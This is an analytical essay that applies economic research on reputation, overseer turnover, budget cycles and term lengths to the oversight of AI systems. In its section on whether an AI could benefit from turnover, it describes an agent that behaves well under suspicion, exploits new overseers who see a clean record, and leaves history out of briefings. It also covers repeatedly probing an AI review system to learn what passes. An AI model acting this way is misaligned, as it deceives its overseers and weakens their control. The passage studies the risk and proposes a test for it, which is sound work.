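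Mailath and Samuelson describe another model, by Ekmekci, in which a ratings agency sees all the results but publishes only a current rating. In one equilibrium, the firm makes high effort except in rare periods when it is punished with a low rating, and reputation effects are permanent. Customers can thus be better protected when they see only the rating than when they see all the results, because they never learn enough to be sure of the firm's type. This protection depends on a competent and honest agency that outlasts the customers.

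### When old conduct drops out of view

Noise makes a long record hard to interpret. Turnover can also make the record short, so that a new overseer knows only what happened recently. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) modelled this case, and their results are summarised by Wolitzky and by Mailath and Samuelson. Short-lived players see only the last few rounds, and the more they trust the long-lived player, the more it gains from exploiting them. An opportunistic long-lived player builds up trust until its visible record is clean, exploits that trust, and starts again.

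A small example with a record of two rounds shows why this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Some vendors are always careful and others are opportunists. Each overseer sees how the vendor treated the last two overseers, but not what it did before that or how long it has been there. Overseers choose a level of reliance between 0 and 1, equal to the probability they assign to the vendor being careful in that round. A vendor earns 6 times this level if it is careful and 10 times if it exploits the overseer, and it values the next round at 80% of the present one. The following behaviour is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by acting differently if the others don't change what they do.

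| What the new overseer sees | Overseer's reliance | Chance that an opportunist is careful | Its total payoff if careful now | Its total payoff if it exploits now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor exploited the last overseer | 0.4 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Vendor exploited the overseer before last, but not the last one | 0.6 | 60% | 22 | 22 |
| Vendor was careful with both | 0.7 | 0% | 22.6 | 23 |

The payoffs include future rounds. In the first row, an opportunist that exploits again earns 10 × 0.4 = 4 now and stays in the same row, and earning 4 a round forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20. If it is careful, it earns only 2.4 now but moves to the second row, which is worth 0.8 × 22 = 17.6 today, for the same total of 20, so it is willing to do either. With a clean record, exploiting earns 7 now and 0.8 × 20 = 16 later, for a total of 23, slightly more than the 22.6 from staying careful.

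The overseers are right to trust as much as they do. In the second row, they know the vendor is an opportunist because they can see what it did two rounds ago. They still rely on it at 0.6 because it is rebuilding its record and will probably be careful. Overseers who see a clean record can't tell an opportunist from a careful vendor. Opportunists have clean records only about 15% of the time, so if about a quarter of all vendors are always careful, about 70% of clean records belong to careful vendors. The other 30% belong to opportunists that are about to exploit the overseer.

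An opportunist builds a clean record and then uses it up about once every seven rounds. If each round is a two-year tenure, the cycle takes about fourteen years, and few people in the agency would have been there long enough to notice it.

A permanent record could stop the cycle. If overseers could see the whole record and never again relied on a vendor that had exploited one of them, a vendor that exploited a fully trusting overseer would earn 10 once and nothing afterwards. A careful vendor would earn 6 in every round, worth 30 in total. An opportunist gets only 23 even at the best point of its cycle, so it too would gain from a longer institutional memory if it could start with a clean record.

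A vendor with something to hide may prefer a short record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a long-lived player that can erase some of its own record, and later players can't tell how much is missing. A vendor that stores its customers' logs and test results has the opportunity to do this. It may also lose them innocently when it closes an old product, which would affect the next overseer in much the same way.

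In the two-round example, an exploited overseer always notices and leaves an accurate note, which makes things easier for overseers. With an AI system, the damage from poor maintenance may appear only two or three overseers later. By then it could look like the latest overseer's failure, and the vendor's record from the years of poor maintenance would still be clean.

### Could an AI system benefit from turnover?

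A vendor has accounts, staff and a reason to want its contract renewed. Many deployed AI systems lack two things they would need to play the vendor's part in these models. The first is goals that their overseers' trust helps them achieve, such as wider permissions or continued operation. The second is a way to tell when an overseer has changed and what the new one can see.

Finally, something would have to connect the model's conduct under one overseer with its conduct under the next. Memory would do this, but consistent goals might be enough. A model with no memory of earlier overseers could still follow the cycle in the table by behaving well whenever the files it could see showed recent suspicion, and exploiting its position whenever they showed a clean record and a new overseer.

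VioGén meets none of these conditions, since it returns the same score for the same answers no matter who is minister. A language model that answers each request without access to earlier ones would have difficulty detecting a handover. The possibility is more serious for an AI agent that keeps notes for months, reads the organisation's email and helps to brief new staff. Such an agent might have more information about the deployment's history than its overseer does, and could leave some of it out of the briefing.

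Model replacement works against this strategy. A model that will be retired within a year has few rounds in which to benefit from a good reputation, so it has less reason to build one unless it cares about what its successor can do and expects that successor to share its goals. But replacement also creates a problem for the overseer, who may not know that the vendor has changed the model and will then credit the new model with a clean record that the old one earned.

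The works on reputation discussed above study firms and abstract players, so they show what an AI system would need in order to gain from overseer turnover, but they do not test whether any system does. A direct test would give an agent with persistent memory a series of simulated overseers. Each new overseer would receive either the full record or only the last few weeks of it, depending on the run, and the agent would know which. If the agent behaved worse after every handover, it might only have lost useful context. The results would fit the limited-record model much better if it behaved worse only when it knew that the new overseer could not see the older evidence.

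### A successor who inherits the rules of approval

In the models so far, the successor risks being exploited. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers a successor who uses an inherited AI system to exploit others. He is concerned about a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions and later comes under an autocrat's control.

AI outputs are uncertain, so an agency that must defend its decisions in law needs a procedure for acting on them. The agency sets thresholds, requires reasons and keeps records, so that each proposed action either passes review or is flagged. Peterson calls the boundary between these outcomes the "alignment surface", a term that has little to do with alignment in the usual AI-safety sense. Officials acting in good faith draw this boundary to control the administration, but a later government can study it to learn which actions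 will pass without scrutiny.

In his example, an executive wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the executive must persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give matching explanations, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model does most of the review, the executive's staff can revise a submission until it passes, then use what they learned in the next case.

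The model has three stages. In the first, legislation, organisational design and long-term investment fix the safeguards, *r*. In the second, institutions under pressure to modernise take the safeguards as given and choose the AI system's scale, *x*, and codification, *s*. Scale is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review. Codification is how standardised and repeatable that review is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third, a successor, who is an autocrat with some probability, inherits the safeguards and the AI system.

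There are three kinds of safeguard. Access controls limit how many versions of a proposal political leaders can put through review. Separating the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out makes the feedback harder to exploit. Courts and appeal bodies can reverse a harmful action before it has much effect.

As AI review covers more cases, it tends to rely more on fixed rules because human reviewers are scarce. If reviewers can handle 10% of the government's cases and AI review covers 40%, a quarter of the AI-reviewed cases can go to a person. If coverage doubles to 80%, only an eighth can, and the agency has to settle more of the doubtful cases by fixed rules.

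An autocratic successor can break the law openly or work within the rules, looking for actions of doubtful legality that pass review and weaken the limits on power. In Peterson's main version, the probability that at least one attempt within the rules succeeds is

1 − exp(−(*m* + *n* · *x* · *s*))

*m* is the baseline exposure without any standardised system, and *n* measures how strongly scale and codification together add to it. Stronger safeguards reduce both. The expression in the inner brackets is the expected number of successful moves. If these occur independently, the chance of none is exp(−(*m* + *n* · *x* · *s*)), and the formula gives the chance of at least one.

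With illustrative values of *m* = 0.05 and *n* = 0.5, a system with a scale of 0.4 and codification of 0.5 gives an autocrat a 14% chance of success. Raising scale to 0.8 and codification to 0.9 increases that chance to 34%. Both figures assume that an autocrat has already taken office. If the chance of an autocrat taking office is 10%, the overall risks are 1.4% and 3.4%.

Peterson then defines a critical scale, above which the autocrat's chance of success exceeds a level *p* that the designers regard as too high:

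critical scale = (−ln(1 − *p*) − *m*) / (*n* · *s*)

If *p* is 25% and codification is 0.5, AI review could cover about 95% of decisions before reaching that level. At a codification of 0.9, the limit falls to about 53%. The critical scale depends on the *p* someone chooses, so nothing special happens there. Peterson writes that the danger rises sharply as the system grows and its criteria stabilise, but with codification fixed, each increase in scale adds slightly less risk than the one before. Risk accelerates only if scale and codification rise together, or in a version of the model where the autocrat needs several successful moves.

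### When more codification starts to do harm

Codification also protects the public, because it makes open lawbreaking easier to detect. Peterson assumes that this benefit is large at first and then shrinks, as the most blatant abuses become impossible to hide. But codification also helps someone working within the rules, and that help doesn't shrink in the same way. Further codification can therefore increase the total risk after some point.

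This example keeps *m* and *n* as before and uses a scale of 0.8. It assumes that open lawbreaking succeeds 40% of the time with no codification, and that this chance falls as 0.4 × exp(−3*s*), a form Peterson uses in an appendix. The total risk under an autocrat is then about 43% with no codification, falls to a minimum of 29% when codification is about 0.41, and rises to 38% when codification is complete. Halving the scale moves the minimum to about 0.62.

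In this example, even complete codification is safer than none. Further reform does harm past the turning point, but an agency beyond that point may still be much better off than before it started. There isn't always a turning point, though. Clearer rules may settle some of the doubtful cases that an autocrat would otherwise exploit, and Peterson acknowledges that the harmful effect can disappear if the rules settle those cases fast enough.

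He also separates two things that codification usually combines. Auditability means overseers can trace and challenge decisions, for example through detailed logs. Standardisation means the line between passing and failing stays the same from case to case, so insiders can learn it. In the model, more auditability never increases the risk, and more standardisation never reduces it. The turning point arises only when a reform increases both. The model is therefore a poor argument against keeping records, but it is a reason to restrict who can repeatedly submit a proposal and see why it failed.

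### Why a temporary expansion persists

When a government expands AI review in a crisis, the expansion can outlast the crisis. If budget cuts push an agency to put 80% of its decisions through the system at a standardisation of 0.9, a later democratic government would have to reduce standardisation to about 0.59 to bring an autocrat's chance of success back to 25%. Each equal cut in standardisation removes slightly more risk than the one before, but it may also be harder to make. If the difficulty rises faster than the benefit, the government will stop when the next cut is no longer worth the effort. If it stops at 0.7, the chance is still 28%, and its successors inherit a riskier system than it would have built from scratch, even though each of its decisions was sensible.

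Peterson proves that this can happen, but his proof assumes much of what causes it. He treats the scale of the system as fixed after the crisis and requires the cost of the last repairs to exceed their benefit. A government that could cheaply send half the cases back to human reviewers would not face the same problem. The cost of doing so depends on staff and software, and probably differs a great deal between agencies.

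The same caution applies to the whole model, which is theoretical and has not been tested against data. Nobody has measured *n* for a real agency, so the 14% and 34% are only illustrations of the formula. Peterson does propose tests. If the model is right, contested actions that pass review should be more common after a change of government where AI review is broad and standardised, and where insiders get quick feedback from it. After a crisis, agencies should keep their audit trails but undo only some of the standardisation.

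Peterson assumes that institutions adopt AI in good faith and take the risk of a future autocrat into account. He notes that decision-makers with short horizons are more likely to go too far in adopting AI, so a departing overseer's short horizon would make the successor's inheritance worse. But the danger he describes requires a hostile successor with enough authority to test the system repeatedly. Most new ministers and agency heads don't fit this description. They are more likely to struggle to understand the system than to exploit it, and the stable rules and detailed records that worry Peterson would mostly help them.

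## Election-year spending: what the cross-country studies show

Rogoff's model predicts that incumbents who want to stay in office will favour whatever the public can see before an election. Governments have kept budget records for decades, so economists can test this prediction against hundreds of elections. Budgets are only a distant proxy for the oversight of AI systems, but they show how much incumbents change their behaviour as a known date approaches.

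### How to estimate a political budget cycle

Comparing election years with other years can mislead, because an election may coincide with a recession or take place in a country where spending was already growing. Economists therefore use panel data, which follow the same countries over many years. Suppose public spending rises by 1.2 percentage points of GDP in a country that holds an election and by 0.7 points in similar countries that do not vote that year. The 0.7 points probably reflect something that affected all the countries, so a *year effect* subtracts them. If spending in the voting country usually grows 0.2 points faster than elsewhere, a *country effect* subtracts that too. The remaining 0.3 points are the estimate for this election, and the regression in effect averages such estimates over all the elections in the data.

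Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, applied this method to quarterly accounts of the 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2024. In simplified form, their equation is

Δy = δ · Election + controls + country effect + quarter effect + error

Δy is the change in a budget item, as a share of GDP, from the same quarter a year earlier. Election equals 1 in the quarter of an election and the three quarters before it, and 0 otherwise, so δ measures how much the item changes in those four quarters. The controls include economic growth, unemployment, public debt and the item's own past values.

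The estimate can still be wrong if the incumbent chooses the election date. Suppose a prime minister calls an early election during a boom, when GDP has grown by 4% and public spending by 2%. Spending falls from 40% of GDP to about 39.2% before the election, although the government cut nothing. If a government collapses in a recession, spending as a share of GDP may already be rising before the early election, which biases the estimate upwards. Controlling for growth removes some of this bias, but researchers cannot control for everything a prime minister knows about the coming months. Many studies therefore analyse scheduled elections separately or drop the early ones.

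### Combining the studies

Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. The studies measured budgets in different units, so he converted each result into a partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression. The result lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely elections and the budget item move together after accounting for the control variables.

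The average partial correlation with elections was about 0.05 for spending, −0.05 for revenue and −0.11 for the budget balance. Governments thus spend more, collect less and run larger deficits around elections. The effects are statistically significant but small. Squaring 0.05 gives 0.0025, so elections account for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in spending that the controls leave unexplained.

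Philips found little sign that incumbents favour particular visible items. Neither current spending, such as salaries, nor capital spending, such as roads, rose reliably before elections. Grants from one level of government to another showed the strongest effect of any spending category.

These averages can mislead if researchers or journals discard statistically insignificant results, a problem known as publication bias. Without this bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true effect, and a graph of estimates against their precision should look like a symmetrical funnel. Publication bias removes part of one side of the funnel, because an imprecise estimate is statistically significant only if it is large.

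Cazals and Mandon (2016), in *Political Budget Cycles*, tested for this with 1,331 usable estimates from 57 cross-country studies. They fitted the equation

r = β₀ + β₁ · SE + error

where SE is the standard error of each correlation. If β₁ is positive, less precise studies report larger effects. β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would report, and so their estimate of the true cycle. It came to between 0.021 and 0.033, with β₁ between 0.64 and 0.92. The table uses round values of 0.03 and 0.8 to show what this implies.

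| Approximate observations in the study | Standard error | Smallest significant correlation | Average correlation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A study with 400 observations would on average report more than twice the true effect. Cazals and Mandon also found that t-values bunched around 2, the usual threshold for significance, which suggests that researchers did not report everything they found.

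Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, used 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence of selective reporting, although the problem had become less severe over 25 years. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Political Budget Cycles*, used over 1,700 regressions from 58 studies and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but less than the literature suggests.

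A lopsided funnel can also arise without selective reporting, because small samples may come from places where cycles really are larger, such as new democracies with few years of data. In the 2016 analysis, the asymmetry disappeared once the regression allowed for differences between authors, who may vary in the countries they study as well as in their reporting habits.

Publication bias also seems to depend on what researchers expect to find. Klomp (2023), in *Political budget cycles in military expenditures*, analysed more than 200 estimates and found a weak fall in military spending before elections, with no sign of publication bias. A government could plausibly raise defence spending to create jobs or cut it to pay for something more popular, so a result in either direction is publishable.

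Philips also corrected for publication bias and still found a significant cycle. His results may differ from the 2019 study's partly because the two included different papers. Nearly half of his estimates come from single-country studies, which Cazals and Mandon left out, and he found larger spending cycles around state and municipal elections than around national ones.

An average is also a poor guide to any particular country. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes* (2013) covered 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005 and found that elections hardly affected fiscal policy in most of them. The exceptions included both young and established democracies.

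### Recent estimates

In the EU, Afonso and colleagues estimated that primary spending, which excludes interest on debt, rises by 0.49 percentage points of GDP in the run-up to an election. The standard error is 0.15, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.8. Primary spending in these countries averages about 43% of GDP, so the estimated rise is a little over 1% of that spending. The study found no detectable change in revenue.

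Public wages, purchases and investment all rose. The rise in investment fits poorly with Rogoff's model, in which incumbents cut investment to pay for visible spending, but some investment, such as a new road, is also visible to voters. The evidence for this rise is also weak. It is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level, and not even at that level when Afonso and colleagues measure changes from one quarter to the next.

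They found these effects around regular elections but not around early ones, defined as those held at least two quarters ahead of schedule. Governments may need time to write extra spending into a budget. If so, an overseer who faces an unexpected reshuffle would have little chance to produce a similar burst of launches. But the result for early elections may also be insignificant because there were too few of them to detect an effect. Philips found that studies limited to elections on predetermined dates tend to report smaller cycles, as did Cazals and Mandon, so the contrast is less settled than the EU results suggest.

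de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, studied up to 104 countries from 1993 to 2022. Their accounts were annual, so they divided each election between two years. An election in March 2020, for example, counts as 3/12 in 2020 and 9/12 in 2019. They estimated that an election widens the primary deficit by 0.6 percentage points of GDP and raises primary spending by 0.5 points. Since primary spending averages only 23% of GDP in these countries, the proportional rise is about twice that in the EU. Dropping elections held early or late gave similar estimates for the deficit and total spending.

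The deficit did not shrink significantly in the year after an election. Spending fell, but about half of the drop was in public investment. An incumbent who spends on wages before an election may therefore leave the next government with a larger debt and fewer new projects.

The same study found no significant difference between democracies and non-democracies. Even officials who face little risk of losing an election may want to show that they have public support, so a reappointment that looks like a formality could still affect what an overseer does.

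Total spending can stay the same while its use changes. *Political Budget Cycles in U.S. Municipalities* (Bee and Moulton, 2015) examined 268 US cities from 1970 to 2004 and found no evidence that total spending or taxes changed in election years. But municipal employment rose by 0.7%, with increases in police, education and sanitation workers. In a city with 5,000 employees, that would be 35 extra people. An AI agency could similarly keep its budget constant while moving engineers from monitoring to a launch, and its accounts might show nothing unusual.

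### Fiscal rules as a brake

Many governments have adopted fiscal rules, which set numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending. de Haan and colleagues scored the rules in the countries they studied by legal force, coverage and enforcement, among other things. They found election effects only where the rules were weak, and the effects were no longer significant above a score of 1.5 (the scale in their graphs runs from 0 to 4). They report that an earlier study, *Do fiscal rules constrain political budget cycles?*, also found that strong rules restrain election-year budgets.

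This does not show that the rules caused the restraint, since a government willing to adopt a strict rule may have been cautious anyway. High debt alone may have a similar effect. In the EU study, an election raised primary spending by 0.58 percentage points of GDP in countries with debt below 90% of GDP, but by about 0.10 points in more indebted ones. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant.

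López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025), in *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, tried to isolate the effect of the rules by using the spread of such rules between countries. They studied EU countries and their regions from 1995 to 2022. Strong rules tended to restrain election-year spending, but governments turned to tax cuts instead, perhaps as another way to please voters.

A rule about AI launches could have a similar side effect. If a government banned new AI services in the three months before an election, an agency might expand an existing service or call a new one a pilot. Whoever wrote the rule would have to decide whether those count as launches, and then check whether agencies were complying.

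### Voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness

The closest analogue to AI monitoring in this literature is spending on disaster preparedness, because its benefits also come later and are often harms that don't occur. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage in 3,141 counties. Preparedness included flood protection, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. The study used county and year effects to compare each county with itself over time and to remove the influence of nationwide changes.

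Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet a dollar of preparedness reduced later damage by more than $7 within one election cycle, and by about $15 in total. The exact ratio is uncertain. If a county receives preparedness money after an unusually bad hurricane, its next few years will probably be milder anyway, and the estimated benefit could include some of that difference. But even at a third of the estimated return, preparedness would save much more than it cost.

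Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might not reward spending on disaster prevention. Relief payments go to identifiable people, while a levee protects everyone behind it. News coverage follows disasters. Voters can't see how much damage a flood would have done without the levee, and the flood may come years after the president who funded the levee has left office.

Voters may nevertheless want preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans and found that a large majority supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. Many mentioned prevention before the interviewers did, and ballot measures to fund it passed as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't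 just giving the answer that sounded responsible. Gilens and colleagues argue that voters may fail to reward prevention because they don't hear about it, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

The two studies are compatible, since one measures election results and the other mostly measures preferences, but they suggest different remedies. If people don't value prevention, publishing more about it will achieve little. If they value it but don't know who provides it, an agency could help its overseers get credit by publishing the faults its monitoring found and what it did about them.

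For an AI overseer, monitoring corresponds to preparedness, and a prompt response to a public failure corresponds to relief. The comparison is weaker for relief, because people may well blame an overseer for approving a faulty system, whereas nobody blames a president for causing a hurricane. A successor who takes over shortly before a failure can win credit for the clean-up without much blame for the approval, and so may have even less reason to look for inherited faults early.

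Most AI overseers also answer to a minister or a board instead of directly to voters. A superior can demand monitoring reports that voters would never read, which should reduce the information problem. The election findings don't show whether superiors do this.

### What an AI study would have to measure

None of the budget studies measures oversight quality. AI services would be a small part of what EU governments record as intermediate consumption, the goods and services they buy and use up. That category is about 6% of GDP and rose by only about 0.03 percentage points before elections. Even a large increase in AI purchases would not show whether anyone had tested the systems.

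An equivalent study for AI would need dated records from many agencies. Launch dates would show whether agencies launch more services before elections. For audits, researchers would need both the planned and the actual dates, because a list of completed audits does not show which ones an agency postponed. Some governments restrict announcements during election campaigns, so launches might bunch just before the campaign begins and then stop. A study that looked only at the last few weeks before an election could mistake that pause for restraint.

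Incident disclosures also need two dates: when the incident occurred and when the agency disclosed it. Suppose an agency normally discloses 12 AI incidents a quarter, but discloses 8 in the quarter before an election and 16 in the quarter after. If 12 incidents occurred in each quarter, the agency disclosed four of them late. If 8 occurred before the election and 16 after, the disclosures were on time and the number of incidents rose, perhaps because the agency had rushed out a new service.

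Researchers would need data from several countries, or from cities that vote in different years. Within one country, all national agencies face the same election, so controlling for the quarter would also remove the change the researchers wanted to measure. If each of the 27 EU countries votes every four years, 25 years of data contain about 170 elections, but five years contain only about 34. If the effects are as small as those in the budget studies, researchers could easily miss a real cycle in five years of AI records. They could at least guard against publication bias by announcing before they begin which outcomes they will test, and reporting all of them.

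Even a clear cycle in launches and audits would mostly be evidence about ministers seeking another term, not about the horizon problem. To separate the effect of a short horizon from that of wanting re-election, researchers would need to compare officials whose remaining time in office differs for reasons unrelated to their ambitions, for example because a lottery assigned their term lengths.

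## Natural experiments on term length, turnover and long tenure

Comparing overseers who left early with those who stayed can mislead about the effects of short tenures. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 AI systems are failing. The overseers of 6 failing systems leave within a year, perhaps to escape blame, and so do the overseers of 18 of the 90 sound systems. Then a quarter of the overseers who left early had a failing system, compared with about 5% of those who stayed, even though no departure caused a failure. Good officials may also stay longer because their superiors want to keep them, which would make long tenure look more useful than it is.

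In the United States, the partner in charge of auditing a listed company must hand over after at most five years. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied 3,973 partner changes between 2008 and 2014. Early changes tended to coincide with serious problems, such as accounts that the company had to restate, but not when a retirement, a promotion or another ordinary event explained the change. Audit problems therefore seem to cause early changes, though a simple comparison would have made short tenure look like the cause of the problems.

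A lottery avoids this problem. If chance decides who gets the longer term, the people with long and short terms should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference in their work probably comes from the length of the term.

### Terms drawn by lot

Argentina's lower house normally renews half its seats every two years. When democracy returned in December 1983, all 254 deputies took office together, so half of them had to start with a two-year term instead of the usual four. According to *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008), officials divided the deputies into two groups of 127, balanced by province and party. On 20 January 1984, they drew one of two balls from a lottery drum to decide which group would serve four years.

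Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, compared deputies with two-year and four-year terms over the two years they served together, and found that longer terms increased effort. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* reports that four-year deputies attended about 57% of committee meetings, compared with 50.8% for two-year deputies, and had 95% more bills approved. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an index of six measures, which puts the average four-year deputy above roughly 58% of the two-year deputies. In 2001 the Senate drew lots for terms of two, four or six years. The gap there was 0.46 standard deviations, and senators with longer terms introduced 49% more bills.

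The lower house held only one draw, between two groups that already existed. If the group that drew the longer term happened to contain harder workers, their effort would look like an effect of the longer term. The 2008 draft checked for this by comparing the groups in the weeks between the deputies' arrival and the lottery. They did not yet differ in floor attendance, speeches or bills.

The US states of Arkansas, Texas and Illinois hold similar lotteries. After they redraw their electoral districts, every state senate seat is up for election at once, and a draw decides which seats get two-year terms and which get four-year terms. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared the two groups of senators during their first two years.

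| Senate | Bills introduced, two-year term | Bills introduced, four-year term | Votes missed, two-year term | Votes missed, four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2003 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Texas, 1993–1995 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Texas, 2003 | 60.1 | 76.9 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Illinois, 2003 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 11.1% | 10.7% |

The gap in bills in Arkansas and both gaps in missed votes in Texas are statistically significant. The 2003 gap in bills in Texas is significant only at the loosest conventional level, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. With 31 to 59 senators in each chamber, Titiunik could reliably detect only large effects, so the Illinois figures are weak evidence that term length made no difference there.

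The most convincing comparison comes from Texas in 1993, where senators met for more than two months before drawing lots for two-year or four-year terms on 25 March. Before the draw, those who would get two-year terms missed 2.1% of votes, slightly fewer than the others. Afterwards they missed 4.5%, compared with 2.7% for senators with four-year terms.

Titiunik ranked senators and districts in three states from liberal to conservative and found no detectable sign in any of them that two-year senators matched their districts better. The measure is crude, but the result doesn't support a common argument for short terms, that frequent elections keep politicians close to their voters.

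### Time to recover an investment, or time lost to campaigning

If politicians with short terms do less only because they are busy campaigning, the term-length lotteries have little bearing on AI oversight, since most AI overseers never campaign for votes. The results carry over better if those politicians do less because they may leave office before they can benefit from work that is slow to produce results.

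Dal Bó and Rossi's evidence favours the second explanation. If campaigning were the cause, two-year deputies should have fallen further behind in their second year, when their election was near, but the gap did not widen. The gap was also no larger for deputies from provinces far from Buenos Aires, who would have had to leave the capital to campaign. Six-year senators made more effort than four-year senators during their first two years, when neither group was near an election. Term length also mattered more to politicians in competitive seats. Politicians in safe seats can expect to stay anyway, so a longer term gives them little extra time to recover an investment.

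The investment might be early effort that builds experience. In the 2008 draft's model, legislators who work hard now find later work easier, and those with longer terms are more likely to benefit. That benefit has to outweigh two reasons for them to work less at first: their next election is further away, and they can spread their work over more years.

Campaigning cannot easily explain the gap between the groups in Argentina, where voters choose between party lists and deputies who were not up for election campaigned for their parties too. This test is limited, though, because campaigning might still distract politicians who have to win their own seats. Titiunik leaves the explanation open for the American states. In Illinois, two-year senators raised far more money than their colleagues only in the last six months before the election, about $239,000 compared with $102,000. The sessions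 in Texas and Arkansas had ended more than a year before that stage of the election cycle, so fundraising is unlikely to explain the differences in legislative work, though trips home and public speeches still could.

These studies measured politicians' effort before anyone had left because of a short term, so the gap reflects what politicians expected and not a loss of institutional memory. This makes the studies some of the cleanest evidence for the horizon problem. However, they measured attendance and the number of bills introduced, not the quality of the bills. The two-year deputies could also run again, so their expected remaining tenure was often longer than two years.

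It is less clear how legislators behave when they know they must leave. Arkansas limited how many terms a senator could serve, so the lottery also determined who reached their last term first. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, compared 64 senators who either could not run again or had one election left. They found no detectable effect on five measures of legislative work, and could rule out very large falls on most of these measures but not moderate ones. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall used data on about 6,000 state legislators and found that individuals sponsored fewer bills once they could no longer seek re-election than they had before. The larger study is the better guide to the average effect, especially since the Arkansas senators had won an average of 88% of the vote and may never have much feared losing.

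### When a new party replaces the staff

Turnover among leaders can cause turnover among the staff who do the daily work. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies this in Brazilian municipalities, where a new mayor's party can replace many school staff.

Comparing all municipalities that changed party with all those that did not would mislead, because voters may remove a party whose schools are already getting worse. The study uses a *regression-discontinuity design*, which concentrates on close elections. A party that wins by a handful of votes has probably governed much like one that loses by a handful, and bad weather on election day could have reversed either result. In simplified form, the researchers estimate

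score = α + β · Lost + γ · margin + δ · (Lost × margin) + controls + error

Lost equals 1 if the incumbent party lost, and margin is its vote share minus that of its strongest opponent. The regression fits a separate line to the test scores on each side of a tied election. The lines may slope, since parties that win easily may govern differently from those that barely win. β is the jump between the two lines at a margin of zero.

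The design fails if parties can manipulate close results. An earlier draft, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018), found no bunching of narrow wins. Of 42 characteristics of the municipalities and their schools measured in the year before the election, only one jumped at a vote margin of zero.

One year after a change of party, fourth-graders scored 0.08 standard deviations lower and eighth-graders 0.05 lower. A fall of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This is small for one child, but it is about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education programmes, and it affected whole school systems. The share of schools with a new head rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of teachers new to their school rose by 11 points. The new heads had less experience in the job.

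Non-municipal schools in the same towns provide a comparison, because the mayor could not replace their staff. Their staffing changed little and their scores did not fall significantly. A local recession or crime wave would probably have affected both kinds of school. Spending does not explain the fall either, since municipalities with a new party temporarily devoted a larger share of their budgets to education.

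It is harder to show that replacing staff caused the whole effect. A change of party raised the replacement rate for heads by 39 percentage points in poorer municipalities and 13 in richer ones, yet scores did not fall detectably more in the poorer ones. Akhtari and colleagues suggest that scores there had less room to fall because they were already so low. Staff in municipalities with a new party also reported less training and less collaboration. The upheaval itself could have caused these problems, even if the new staff were as capable as the old.

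Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian results but found no effect on test scores in Chile using the same design. Party turnover is therefore not always harmful, and its effect may depend on how much power a new mayor has over school staff. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, found that Brazilian mayors who had lost an election disrupted staffing and health care even before they left office.

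### Long-serving mayors and their contractors

A long tenure also gives suppliers time to build a relationship with the person who awards the contracts. This is one route to *capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those they oversee.

Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, examined contracts for public works that Italian municipalities auctioned between 2000 and 2005. The municipality sets a maximum price and firms bid by offering a percentage discount. The study compares mayors who narrowly won another term with newcomers who narrowly beat an incumbent. An additional term had the following effects, all relative to the average:

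| Outcome | Effect of one more term |
|---|---|
| Number of bidders | 11.5% lower |
| Winning discount | 5.7% lower |
| Chance that a firm from the region wins | 5% higher |
| Largest share of a term's contracts that went to one firm | 25.6% higher |

The smaller discount adds about €3,400, or 0.6%, to an average project of €540,000. That is a modest cost per contract, but a municipality pays it repeatedly. In the graphs, the number of bidders and the share of the most successful firm visibly jump at the threshold. The discount and the success of regional firms do not, so the evidence for those two effects is weaker and depends more on the statistical model.

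Coviello and Gagliarducci checked the results using a March 1993 reform that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that began earlier. A mayor who first took office just before the reform could therefore serve one more term than one who took office just after it. Comparing these mayors gave similar results.

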